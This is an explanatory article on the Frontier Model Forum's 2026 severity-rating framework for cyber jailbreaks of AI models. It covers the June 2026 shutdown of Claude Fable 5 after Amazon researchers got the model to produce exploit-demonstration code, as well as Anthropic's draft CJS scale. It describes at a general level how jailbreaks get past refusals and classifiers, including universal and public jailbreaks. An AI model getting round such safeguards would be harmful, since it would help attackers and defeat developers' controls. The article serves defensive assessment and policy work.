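# The Frontier Model Forum's severity ratings for AI jailbreaks

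## What is an AI jailbreak, and what did the Frontier Model Forum propose?

An AI jailbreak is a way of prompting or using an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the developer meant to block. Some jailbreaks produce at worst an embarrassing answer, while others could give someone a dangerous skill they lack. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by several of the largest AI developers, published the first version of a method for rating the severity of jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

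### Safeguards and what gets past them

Developers of large AI models hold back some of what their models can do. Safeguards are the measures that stop misuse, and they come in several forms:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests.
- Classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous.
- Access controls limit who can use a model, or who can use its riskier abilities.
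- Monitoring looks for signs of misuse in an account's activity, so that the developer can close the account.

None of these is completely effective. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the controls that the Forum's members use or are researching, and their known limitations.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* uses a slightly stricter definition that covers only "reproducible techniques", so an answer that nobody can obtain a second time would not qualify.

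Both definitions depend on what the developer intended. When Anthropic made its Claude Fable 5 model available again in the summer of 2026, it published a list of the harms it had built the model's classifiers to prevent and those it had not. If the model helps with something Anthropic never intended to block, that is not a jailbreak, even if the result is unpleasant. Another company may choose to block different harms, so the same answer can be a jailbreak on one model and allowed on another.

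Drawing that line is hard because most cybersecurity skills are dual use, meaning they serve both defence and attack. A consultant hired to test a bank's network looks for the same weaknesses as a thief, and may ask an AI model the same question. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, a June 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, makes the same point about biology, where research abilities that advance drug discovery could also make biological weapons easier to develop. A developer that blocked every question about software flaws would block defenders as well as attackers. Safeguards therefore have to target a narrower range of requests, and they will sometimes stop a harmless request or let a harmful one through even when no one has used a jailbreak.

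Jailbreaks can differ widely in severity, as two invented cases show. In the first, a customer gets a shop's AI assistant to answer a complaint with a string of insults. The developer had trained the model to stay polite, so a safeguard has failed, and the shop is embarrassed. In the second, a person with little technical training gets a leading model to give expert help with breaking into a hospital's computers. The help is correct, and the model gives it every time the person asks, including for other hospitals. Both are jailbreaks by the definition above, and a simple tally of successful jailbreaks would count each once.

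The main difference is what the person can do afterwards that they could not do before. Anyone can write an insult, but very few people can break into a well-defended network, so a model that supplies the missing expertise lets more people attempt it. In its June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum applied much the same test to whole models. It held that a risk deserves special treatment when the model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. Many real cases fall in between. For example, a model that recites a textbook account of a well-known attack may have broken its developer's rule, but the reader could have found most of that information in a library.

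Jailbreaks also vary in how widely they work, and some succeed on only one request. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many different harmful requests, so an attacker does not have to start again for each new task. It is also harder to fix, because a developer that blocks one request at a time leaves the technique intact.

### Rating a jailbreak and rating a model

Many published figures on jailbreaks measure how well a model's safeguards hold up in general, over a large set of attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 54 models and gives the chance that each model's safeguards break within one attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons. A November 2026 report put the chance for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% on the chemical test and 6.2% on the biological one. For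 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4% on the chemical test.

Other organisations measure the same general property in different units. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, compared 39 models' ordinary safety ratings with their scores under jailbreak attacks and found that all of them did worse under attack. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests. Without a correction like this, a model that refused everything would rank first.

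These scores help a buyer choosing between models or a regulator comparing developers' defences. They are much less useful to an engineer assessing a newly reported jailbreak, because a break rate measures how often a model's defences fail, not how bad the worst failure would be. A model with an excellent average can still have one jailbreak that gives reliable help with serious attacks, and frequent failures may each give away very little.

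The Forum's framework rates individual jailbreak techniques, but a rating also depends on the model, because a technique can only unlock what the model is able to do. The same technique might deserve a low rating on a weak model and a high one on a strong model, and a rating could become outdated when a developer releases a more capable successor.

A severity rating, even a correct one, is only one input to triage, the sorting of reported flaws by how urgently each needs attention. Security specialists distinguish severity (how bad a flaw is) from priority (how soon to act on it). Priority also depends on the threat, the exposure and the cost of repair. Suppose a severe jailbreak affects only a test version of a model that a dozen vetted researchers can use, while a less severe one is circulating on public message boards and works on a product with hundreds of millions of users. The developer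 might reasonably deal with the less severe one first.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum and announced it on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. Frontier models are the most advanced AI models of the day. The Forum's mandates are to identify good safety practices and support standards, to advance safety research, and to help companies, governments and independent experts share information. It focuses on severe dangers to the public, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

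The companies that the Frontier Model Forum serves also support and govern it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) calls it an "industry-supported non-profit" and puts its operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The report names six board members, one each from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and most of them hold policy or public affairs posts. To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of work on safety, and intends to contribute. This arrangement gives the Forum access to the people who deal with jailbreaks every day, but it also means that the Forum's backers have a stake in how serious those jailbreaks appear to be.

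It is less certain whether all six companies are still members. In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's home page listed only its four founders. The November announcement of the rating framework included statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta. These omissions don't show that any company has left.

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from biosafety thresholds to the security of AI agents. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme supported by the four founders and several philanthropies. Since March 2025 its members have had an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Much of the Forum's written work surveys what the member companies already do. A rating method is different because other people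 are meant to use it and get consistent results.

The surveys help explain why these companies would want one. Every member has published what the Forum calls a frontier AI framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards or too dangerous to release as it stands. The Forum's June 2025 report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, describes two thresholds that members typically apply in sequence. A company first determines whether a model could enable extreme harm if released without additional safeguards. If it could, the company then judges whether the safeguards it has added reduce the danger enough. Amazon, for instance, evaluates whether its safeguards prevent malicious users from reliably drawing out the dangerous ability.

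That second judgement is largely about jailbreaks. The hospital case, unlike the insulting shop assistant, could overturn it, because the company would have released a dangerous model relying on safeguards that an untrained person can get past. A company that cannot tell these two kinds of failure apart does not know whether its grounds for releasing the model still hold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that by February 2026 every member's framework listed advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also acknowledges that companies can find it difficult to set thresholds and develop safeguards for these threats.

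### The November 2026 release

The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats, Version 1.0, was announced without a date, but the technology site Tom's Hardware covered its release on 10 November 2026. An assessor scores a jailbreak in four categories (capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery), and the framework combines the scores. Its stated aims are to give developers, security researchers and policymakers a common measure for comparing findings, and to help decide which flaws need attention first. The framework does not cover jailbreaks that assist with biological or chemical weapons, although the Forum has worked on those dangers for years.

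The Forum argues that without a common measure, two organisations may assess the same jailbreak differently, and teams may spend their limited time on minor problems while serious ones wait. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and tests models for several developers before release, has a related complaint from outside the companies. He and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the labs listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity. A shared scale might narrow that dispute, provided both sides accept the scale.

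*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the Tom's Hardware report, called the framework a "CVSS-style rating system" in its headline. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is an older, widely used standard for rating the severity of software flaws. It converts answers to a fixed set of questions about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. The Forum's announcement does not mention CVSS, but the newsletter Resilient Cyber had already considered an AI counterpart in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, which discussed Anthropic's proposal of 30 June 2026 for an industry-wide scale.

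The announcement includes statements from five companies that helped write the framework, all of them favorable. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 annual report lists three of the five people quoted, from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, as board members. Hart Rossman, a vice president of security at Amazon Web Services, said that the framework gives the industry a "shared, evidence-based way" to rate how serious a bypass is. The Forum is more cautious. It calls Version 1.0 preliminary and says it will keep testing the method on a range of jailbreaks to find out whether separate assessors agree and whether higher ratings correspond to greater danger. Outside experts can send comments until 21 December 2026, and the Forum plans to publish an updated version after reviewing them with its members.

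## Why did a common severity scale become urgent in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak was, and Anthropic's most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, went offline for almost three weeks. They had no agreed method for settling the question. Anthropic proposed an industry-wide severity scale on the day the government lifted its restrictions, and the Frontier Model Forum's framework followed in November.

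### The launch and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use its strongest models to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for everyone else. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions.

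Some jailbreak of Fable 5 was to be expected. Anthropic conceded in its announcement that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. Outside researchers, who were offered a reward for finding one, had spent more than 1,000 hours trying without success, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a short initial test. In April, the institute had found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

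Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, had a jailbreak within two days. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Accounts differ on how deliberate this was. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI*, a report for Fortune, that Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to contact Bessent. Their sources were two people familiar with Amazon, which had an interest in not appearing to have informed on a company it had invested in. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials that Thursday night to share its report, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the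 next morning.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The callers cited a national security threat but gave no details. An export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer who was running a script to detect the cutoff, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

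An official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) suggests that Lutnick intended a complete shutdown, although the directive did not literally order one and some commentators later blamed Anthropic for choosing it. According to the official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

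Access was restored in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. News reports said the episode lasted between 18 days and about three weeks. The controls lasted 18 days and ordinary customers waited 19, according to the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

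### What the jailbreak unlocked

Amazon's report is not public. The fullest description of it comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their initial request but helped with closely related defensive work. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts for testing whether the repairs worked. Moussouris does not consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

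On 12 June, Anthropic described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it changed its account in one respect, adding that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Writing such code goes beyond finding a flaw, and Anthropic wants its classifiers to block the automatic generation of exploits. The code may have been one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, since such scripts often check a repair by attempting the attack.

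The company's main argument was a comparison with other models, which Anthropic reported in its redeployment post:

- Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model.
- All eight models that Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. They were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

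Haiku 4.5 is the most striking model on the list because it is small, cheap and from 2025. If Anthropic is right, an attacker who jailbroke Fable 5 in this way would have gained nothing they couldn't get from a much weaker model.

More than 100 security specialists took a similar view in an open letter to Lutnick on Sunday 14 June. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatories suggests. Moussouris, who signed it, believed at the time that she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

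Anthropic's comparison is also limited to the code that Amazon happened to use, and publicly known flaws are among the easiest for other models to find because they may have appeared in those models' training data. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its post does not describe any test of whether the technique also worked on difficult, undiscovered flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The post also does not give each model's success rate.

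The government has offered very little evidence for its conclusions. Herrera and Nolan report that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but the article doesn't include the results. The same official said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found Anthropic's early changes inadequate and asked for more.

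On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability and whether his department had tested them all against one standard. Rep. Liccardo's office released their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Eight days after the letter, CNAS still described the severity of the flaw as contested.

Anthropic says that by 30 June CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That seems at odds with the decision to pull the model, although strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness. Anthropic has the stronger case on the public record, because it made a specific claim that the government could check, and officials answered with an overall judgement.

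### Anthropic's categories and its safety margin

The two sides disagreed so widely partly because Fable 5's classifiers blocked much that Anthropic did not consider dangerous. After the model returned, Anthropic published a list of harms that sorts cyber use into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
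| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attempting to break into a system to assess its security), developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
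| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, security training | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Some prohibited activities have defensive uses, but Anthropic judges that they help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes much of security professionals' daily work, and a classifier usually cannot identify who sent a request or who authorized the work.

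Most of what Anthropic calls its safety margin consists of blocking low-risk requests as a precaution. Classifiers make mistakes, so the company sets them to block requests that are probably harmless, hoping they will still catch a dangerous request if they slightly misjudge it. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and accepted that this would frustrate users.

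As a result, a person can get past the classifiers and reach only material that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak. It considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor. Outsiders may find the three kinds hard to tell apart, because in each case the model does something its safeguards were supposed to stop. A developer that chooses a wide margin may therefore attract more jailbreak reports, many of them trivial, and appear less safe because of its caution.

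Amazon's finding is hard to place in Anthropic's categories. Discovering a vulnerability is low-risk if other models can also find it and high-risk if they cannot, so classifying that part depends on Anthropic's comparison with other models. Exploit development is on the high-risk list without that condition, so a literal reading would make the exploit demonstration high-risk. Anthropic instead described the whole finding as routine defensive work, presumably because Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. That view of the risk is reasonable, but Anthropic was judging its own product and published the detailed categories only after the dispute.

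Anthropic eventually blocked the behaviour anyway, using a new classifier that stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned in June that trying to remove the capability would weaken the model for defenders. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic itself lists among the models that could reproduce the disputed outputs. If Opus 4.8 can reproduce them, the fix does very little to hinder attackers, even though it disrupts some legitimate work.

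### The June talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that talks were at an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts they cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security specialists think this is impossible for any current model. That standard would also have made severity irrelevant, because even a trivial jailbreak would have kept a model off the market. Anthropic had argued on 12 June that applying such a standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

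According to Herrera and Nolan's summary, Politico reported on 18 June that the two sides were negotiating a deal to restore both models and develop a joint framework for judging when a future jailbreak posed a serious danger.

The technical discussions involved the Commerce Department, the NSA, the national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, became more involved as the discussions grew more detailed. A source told Axios that Brown could go through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists.

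It is unclear what they agreed about jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards", but he did not elaborate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). A few days later he set out the terms for lifting the controls altogether. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists them from a letter seen by Reuters: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

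These terms don't include a method for grading jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed one in its post of 30 June and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Politico had described a framework that the government would help develop. Anthropic published a fuller draft in July and credited the government with feedback.

### Would a shared scale have changed the outcome?

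Anthropic argues that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and that a common scale would help supply one. CNAS argues that the episode showed the need for a standing process to assess such reports, and it wants CAISI and the NSA to run one. These arguments have some merit. The finding reached Treasury Secretary Bessent in a phone call. If Amazon had been expected to state how much further the technique took an attacker than existing tools, he would have heard either a low rating or a reason for a high one.

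But Anthropic told officials during Friday's calls that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could achieve the same results, and it failed to persuade them. On the scale Anthropic drafted in July, a jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating whatever its other features. A low score from Anthropic would have rested on the same tests and come from the same interested party. Both sides would have known precisely what they disagreed about, but they would still have disagreed. Resolving the disagreement would have required an assessor whom officials trusted and more time to repeat the tests than the 90-minute deadline allowed.

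Officials were also worried about the model itself. One told Axios that they did not view other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. An official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the directive, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

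People were also repeating a senator's alarming claim that Mythos had broken into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. According to *The Once and Future Fable 4*, a commentary from late June, a US official later explained that the senator had misunderstood an exercise in which the NSA's own testers started inside those systems.

Poor relations made things worse. Anthropic and the Pentagon had already fallen out over military uses of Claude. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials complained that the company had not taken Amazon's report seriously. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been reachable that Friday, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

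The government's treatment of OpenAI also suggests that the severity of Amazon's finding was not decisive. That same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and Sobhan mentions no jailbreak in reporting this. A government restricting powerful models on general security grounds would probably have acted against Fable 5 even if Amazon's finding had been rated low.

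A scale might have done more to shorten the suspension. CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes, and the House members were still asking Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access. If both sides had agreed on a severity level below which a model could stay online during repairs, they would have had a definite standard to test against. Anthropic might also have known how quickly officials expected it to act. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved at once to fix the flaw or pause access. But a scale could have worked this way only if the government had accepted it beforehand and committed to a response at each level.

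## How does the framework grade a jailbreak?

The framework's four categories are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Ferreira's headline for Tom's Hardware mentions only the first three. SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic's July draft has four very similar measures, but the draft is a separate document and its levels may not match the Forum's.

These categories indicate which facts about a jailbreak matter, but an official score also depends on how the Forum words each level, how it weighs the categories against each other and whether an assessor may override the result. Only the Forum's full document is authoritative on those details.

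### Capability gain

Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with a jailbreak than with the tools and information already available. If a jailbroken model finds a weakness that a free scanning program would also have found, the gain is close to zero, even though the model broke its developer's rules. The gain is large if the weakness would have taken a specialist weeks to find.

A jailbreak's grade depends heavily on the baseline, which is what the assessor assumes the attacker already has. The baseline could be a search engine, standard security tools, or other AI models, including open ones that anyone can download and run without safeguards. In June, Anthropic used other models as its baseline when it argued that the Fable 5 jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

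The assessor also has to decide what kind of attacker to assume. Correct, step-by-step instructions for a well-known attack could greatly expand what a beginner can do but be useless to a professional. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) called its "baselining challenge" an open question and suggested that common industry practices might help. Two assessors who choose different baselines could score the same jailbreak very differently without either making a mistake.

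Baselines also change. When a developer releases a free model with a particular skill, a jailbreak that unlocks that skill in another model gives attackers less than it did before, so its old rating may be too high.

To estimate the gain, developers can start with the capability tests that the Frontier Model Forum describes as part of its members' safety frameworks. These tests give a rough upper limit. Many jailbreaks will fall well short of it, for example because the model gives vaguer or less accurate answers to strange prompts.

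### Scope

Scope is how many harmful tasks, targets or models one jailbreak works on. It ranges from a narrow technique that gets help with a single program to a universal jailbreak.

A jailbreak that works on many tasks may not work on many targets or models. One technique might unlock every kind of cyberattack on one company's model, while another unlocks a single kind of attack on five companies' models. The first gives an attacker more choice, but the second is harder to repair because five developers have to act. Tasks can also be hard to count. Ten requests for slightly different versions of the same malicious program are arguably one task, and counting them as ten would make a narrow jailbreak look broad.

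### Ease of deployment and ease of discovery

Ease of deployment is how little skill and effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into real misuse. It is high if a beginner can paste in a copied prompt and use the answer as it stands. It is lower if the user has to guide the model through many steps, recognise its mistakes and assemble the pieces. According to Moussouris, the Amazon researchers needed several manual steps to get their scripts from Fable 5, which would count towards a lower score.

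Ease of discovery is how likely other people are to find the technique for themselves. When a jailbreak is very hard to find but trivial to use, secrecy matters a great deal. Once somebody posts it online, the difficulty of finding it no longer protects anyone, and an assessor who had already scored it would have reason to review the score.

FAR.AI's tests in July give some idea of how much the cost of finding a jailbreak can vary. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. These results describe whole models and cover chemical and biological attacks as well as cyberattacks, so they are not scores for any one technique. If someone can break a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars, its developer should probably assume that other people will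 too.

### What the framework covers

Version 1.0 covers only cyber threats, although the Frontier Model Forum published five issue briefs on AI and biology between December 2024 and July 2026, including one on thresholds and one on preventing misuse. The Forum may have started with cybersecurity because Anthropic's draft and the dispute over Fable 5 were both about it.

Cyber is also the easier place to begin, because an assessor can run a jailbroken model's code against a test machine and see whether it works. Nobody can safely test instructions for a biological weapon by following them, so an assessor would have to rely much more on expert opinion to estimate the capability gain.

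This limit matters for jailbreaks that work across several fields. If one technique unlocked expert help with both network break-ins and nerve agents, a cyber rating would describe only part of the danger, so a low rating would not mean the technique was harmless.

The framework also leaves out flaws that are not jailbreaks, such as data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists both data poisoning and jailbreaks as vulnerabilities that members may report to each other. Poisoning can be just as serious, but grading it would require different questions.

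### Three invented jailbreaks

The cases and scores below are illustrative. The scores use a made-up scale on which 1 is low, 2 is moderate and 3 is high. None of the numbers comes from the Forum.

- **The narrow case.** A leading model produces a working attack on a previously unknown flaw in one brand of industrial controller. The technique fails on every other product, only a specialist can use it, and finding it took an expert team months.
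- **The public case.** A short text on a popular message board makes a mid-range model answer any question about cyberattacks. The answers save a beginner some time but add only modestly to what free tools and tutorials provide.
- **The worst case.** A similar text, just as public, gets a leading model to give a beginner reliable, expert help with breaking into most company networks.

| Invented case | Capability gain | Scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Sum |
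|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Public | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Worst | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The worst case ranks highest under any sensible rule, but the order of the other two depends on how the assessor combines the scores. Adding the scores puts the public case far above the narrow one and almost level with the worst, even though the public jailbreak's answers are only modestly useful. This is because three of the four categories concern how far and how easily a jailbreak can spread, and only one concerns how much it helps an attacker.

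If capability gain instead set the rating and the other categories only broke ties, the narrow case would outrank the public one. That seems right if the controller runs a city's water supply, but wrong if it runs a car wash while thousands of people are using the public technique to attack small businesses.

Neither rule is obviously better. Capability gain should probably count for more than it does under simple addition, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities does little harm however many people use it. But a modest gain for a very large number of attackers can do more damage than a large gain for one.

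Letting assessors override the calculated result would help with cases like the controller, where an important fact falls outside the categories. But it would also make two organisations more likely to rate the same jailbreak differently, which is the problem the Forum wants a common measure to solve. Requiring a written reason for each override would at least let outsiders see how the assessor's judgement changed the calculated rating.

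## How did Anthropic's earlier draft score a jailbreak?

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a fuller draft of the scale it had proposed on 30 June. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), covered only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic presented the draft as an early attempt that needed criticism. The scale excludes some of what people call jailbreaks, such as getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic publishes those prompts itself and does not regard revealing them as a cybersecurity risk.

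### The four axes

An assessor scores a jailbreak separately on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real problem. The table combines Anthropic's July text with the shorter 30 June wording quoted by Resilient Cyber.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
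|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or tasks |
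| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

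The capability gain axis runs from 0 to 4. Its baseline includes vulnerability scanners, public collections of attack code and other resources that anyone can already use. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model reports ten weaknesses and only one is real, picking it out requires the expertise that the model was supposed to give the attacker.

Anthropic also considers whether the output helps experts "and not only novices", so a jailbreak that teaches beginners what every professional knows would score low, even if it produced many mediocre new attackers. Expert-quality output can still earn a 4 when a beginner asks for it, so the invented hospital break-in would score high.

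In Anthropic's draft, capability gain is about expertise in cyberattacks, and ease of weaponization is about expertise in using language models. The two are easy to confuse because both involve skill. If a technique takes hours of careful prompting by someone who knows the model well, but then produces flawless attack code, it would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. A prompt that anyone can copy, but that returns only textbook material, would score low for capability gain and high for ease of weaponization.

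In practice the two axes are harder to separate. Anthropic measures ease of weaponization up to a working attack, and finishing an attack often takes security knowledge as well as skilled prompting. An assessor might therefore mark down half-finished code on both axes for the same defect.

On the breadth axis, an assessor counts individual vulnerabilities as well as whole classes of them. Broader techniques score higher partly because attacks usually have several stages. An intruder has to get into a network, gain wider permissions and then move between machines, and a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to help with every stage. Anthropic's definition covers targets, tasks and types of attack but not the number of AI models a technique works on, so a technique that defeated five companies' safeguards would not score higher for it.

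### From four scores to one level

If capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old way of slipping commands into a website's database, rates CJS-0 because the same material appears in common tutorials.

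Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each one several times more serious than the level below. Adding up scores may look like the wrong way to produce such a scale, but it can be right under certain conditions. Write *g*, *b*, *w* and *d* for the scores on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, and suppose that one extra point on any axis multiplies the expected harm by the same factor, *r*. Expected harm is then proportional to

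*r*^(*g* + *b* + *w* + *d*)

so adding points means multiplying harm. The magnitude scale for earthquakes relies on the same property of logarithms. If every level covers the same number of points, each level will also be the same number of times worse than the one before.

This reading also explains why Anthropic's scale needs a special rule for zero capability gain. No finite number of points on a logarithmic scale can represent zero harm. A jailbreak that scores zero on another axis can still be harmful. One with zero breadth, for example, still works on one vulnerability, which can be enough to cause harm.

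These conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", and it gives no evidence that a point of breadth multiplies harm by as much as a point of capability gain. The axes also overlap. Once a technique is public, people refine it and share versions that need less skill, so its scores for discoverability and ease of weaponization are likely to rise together. Adding the two scores partly counts the same development twice.

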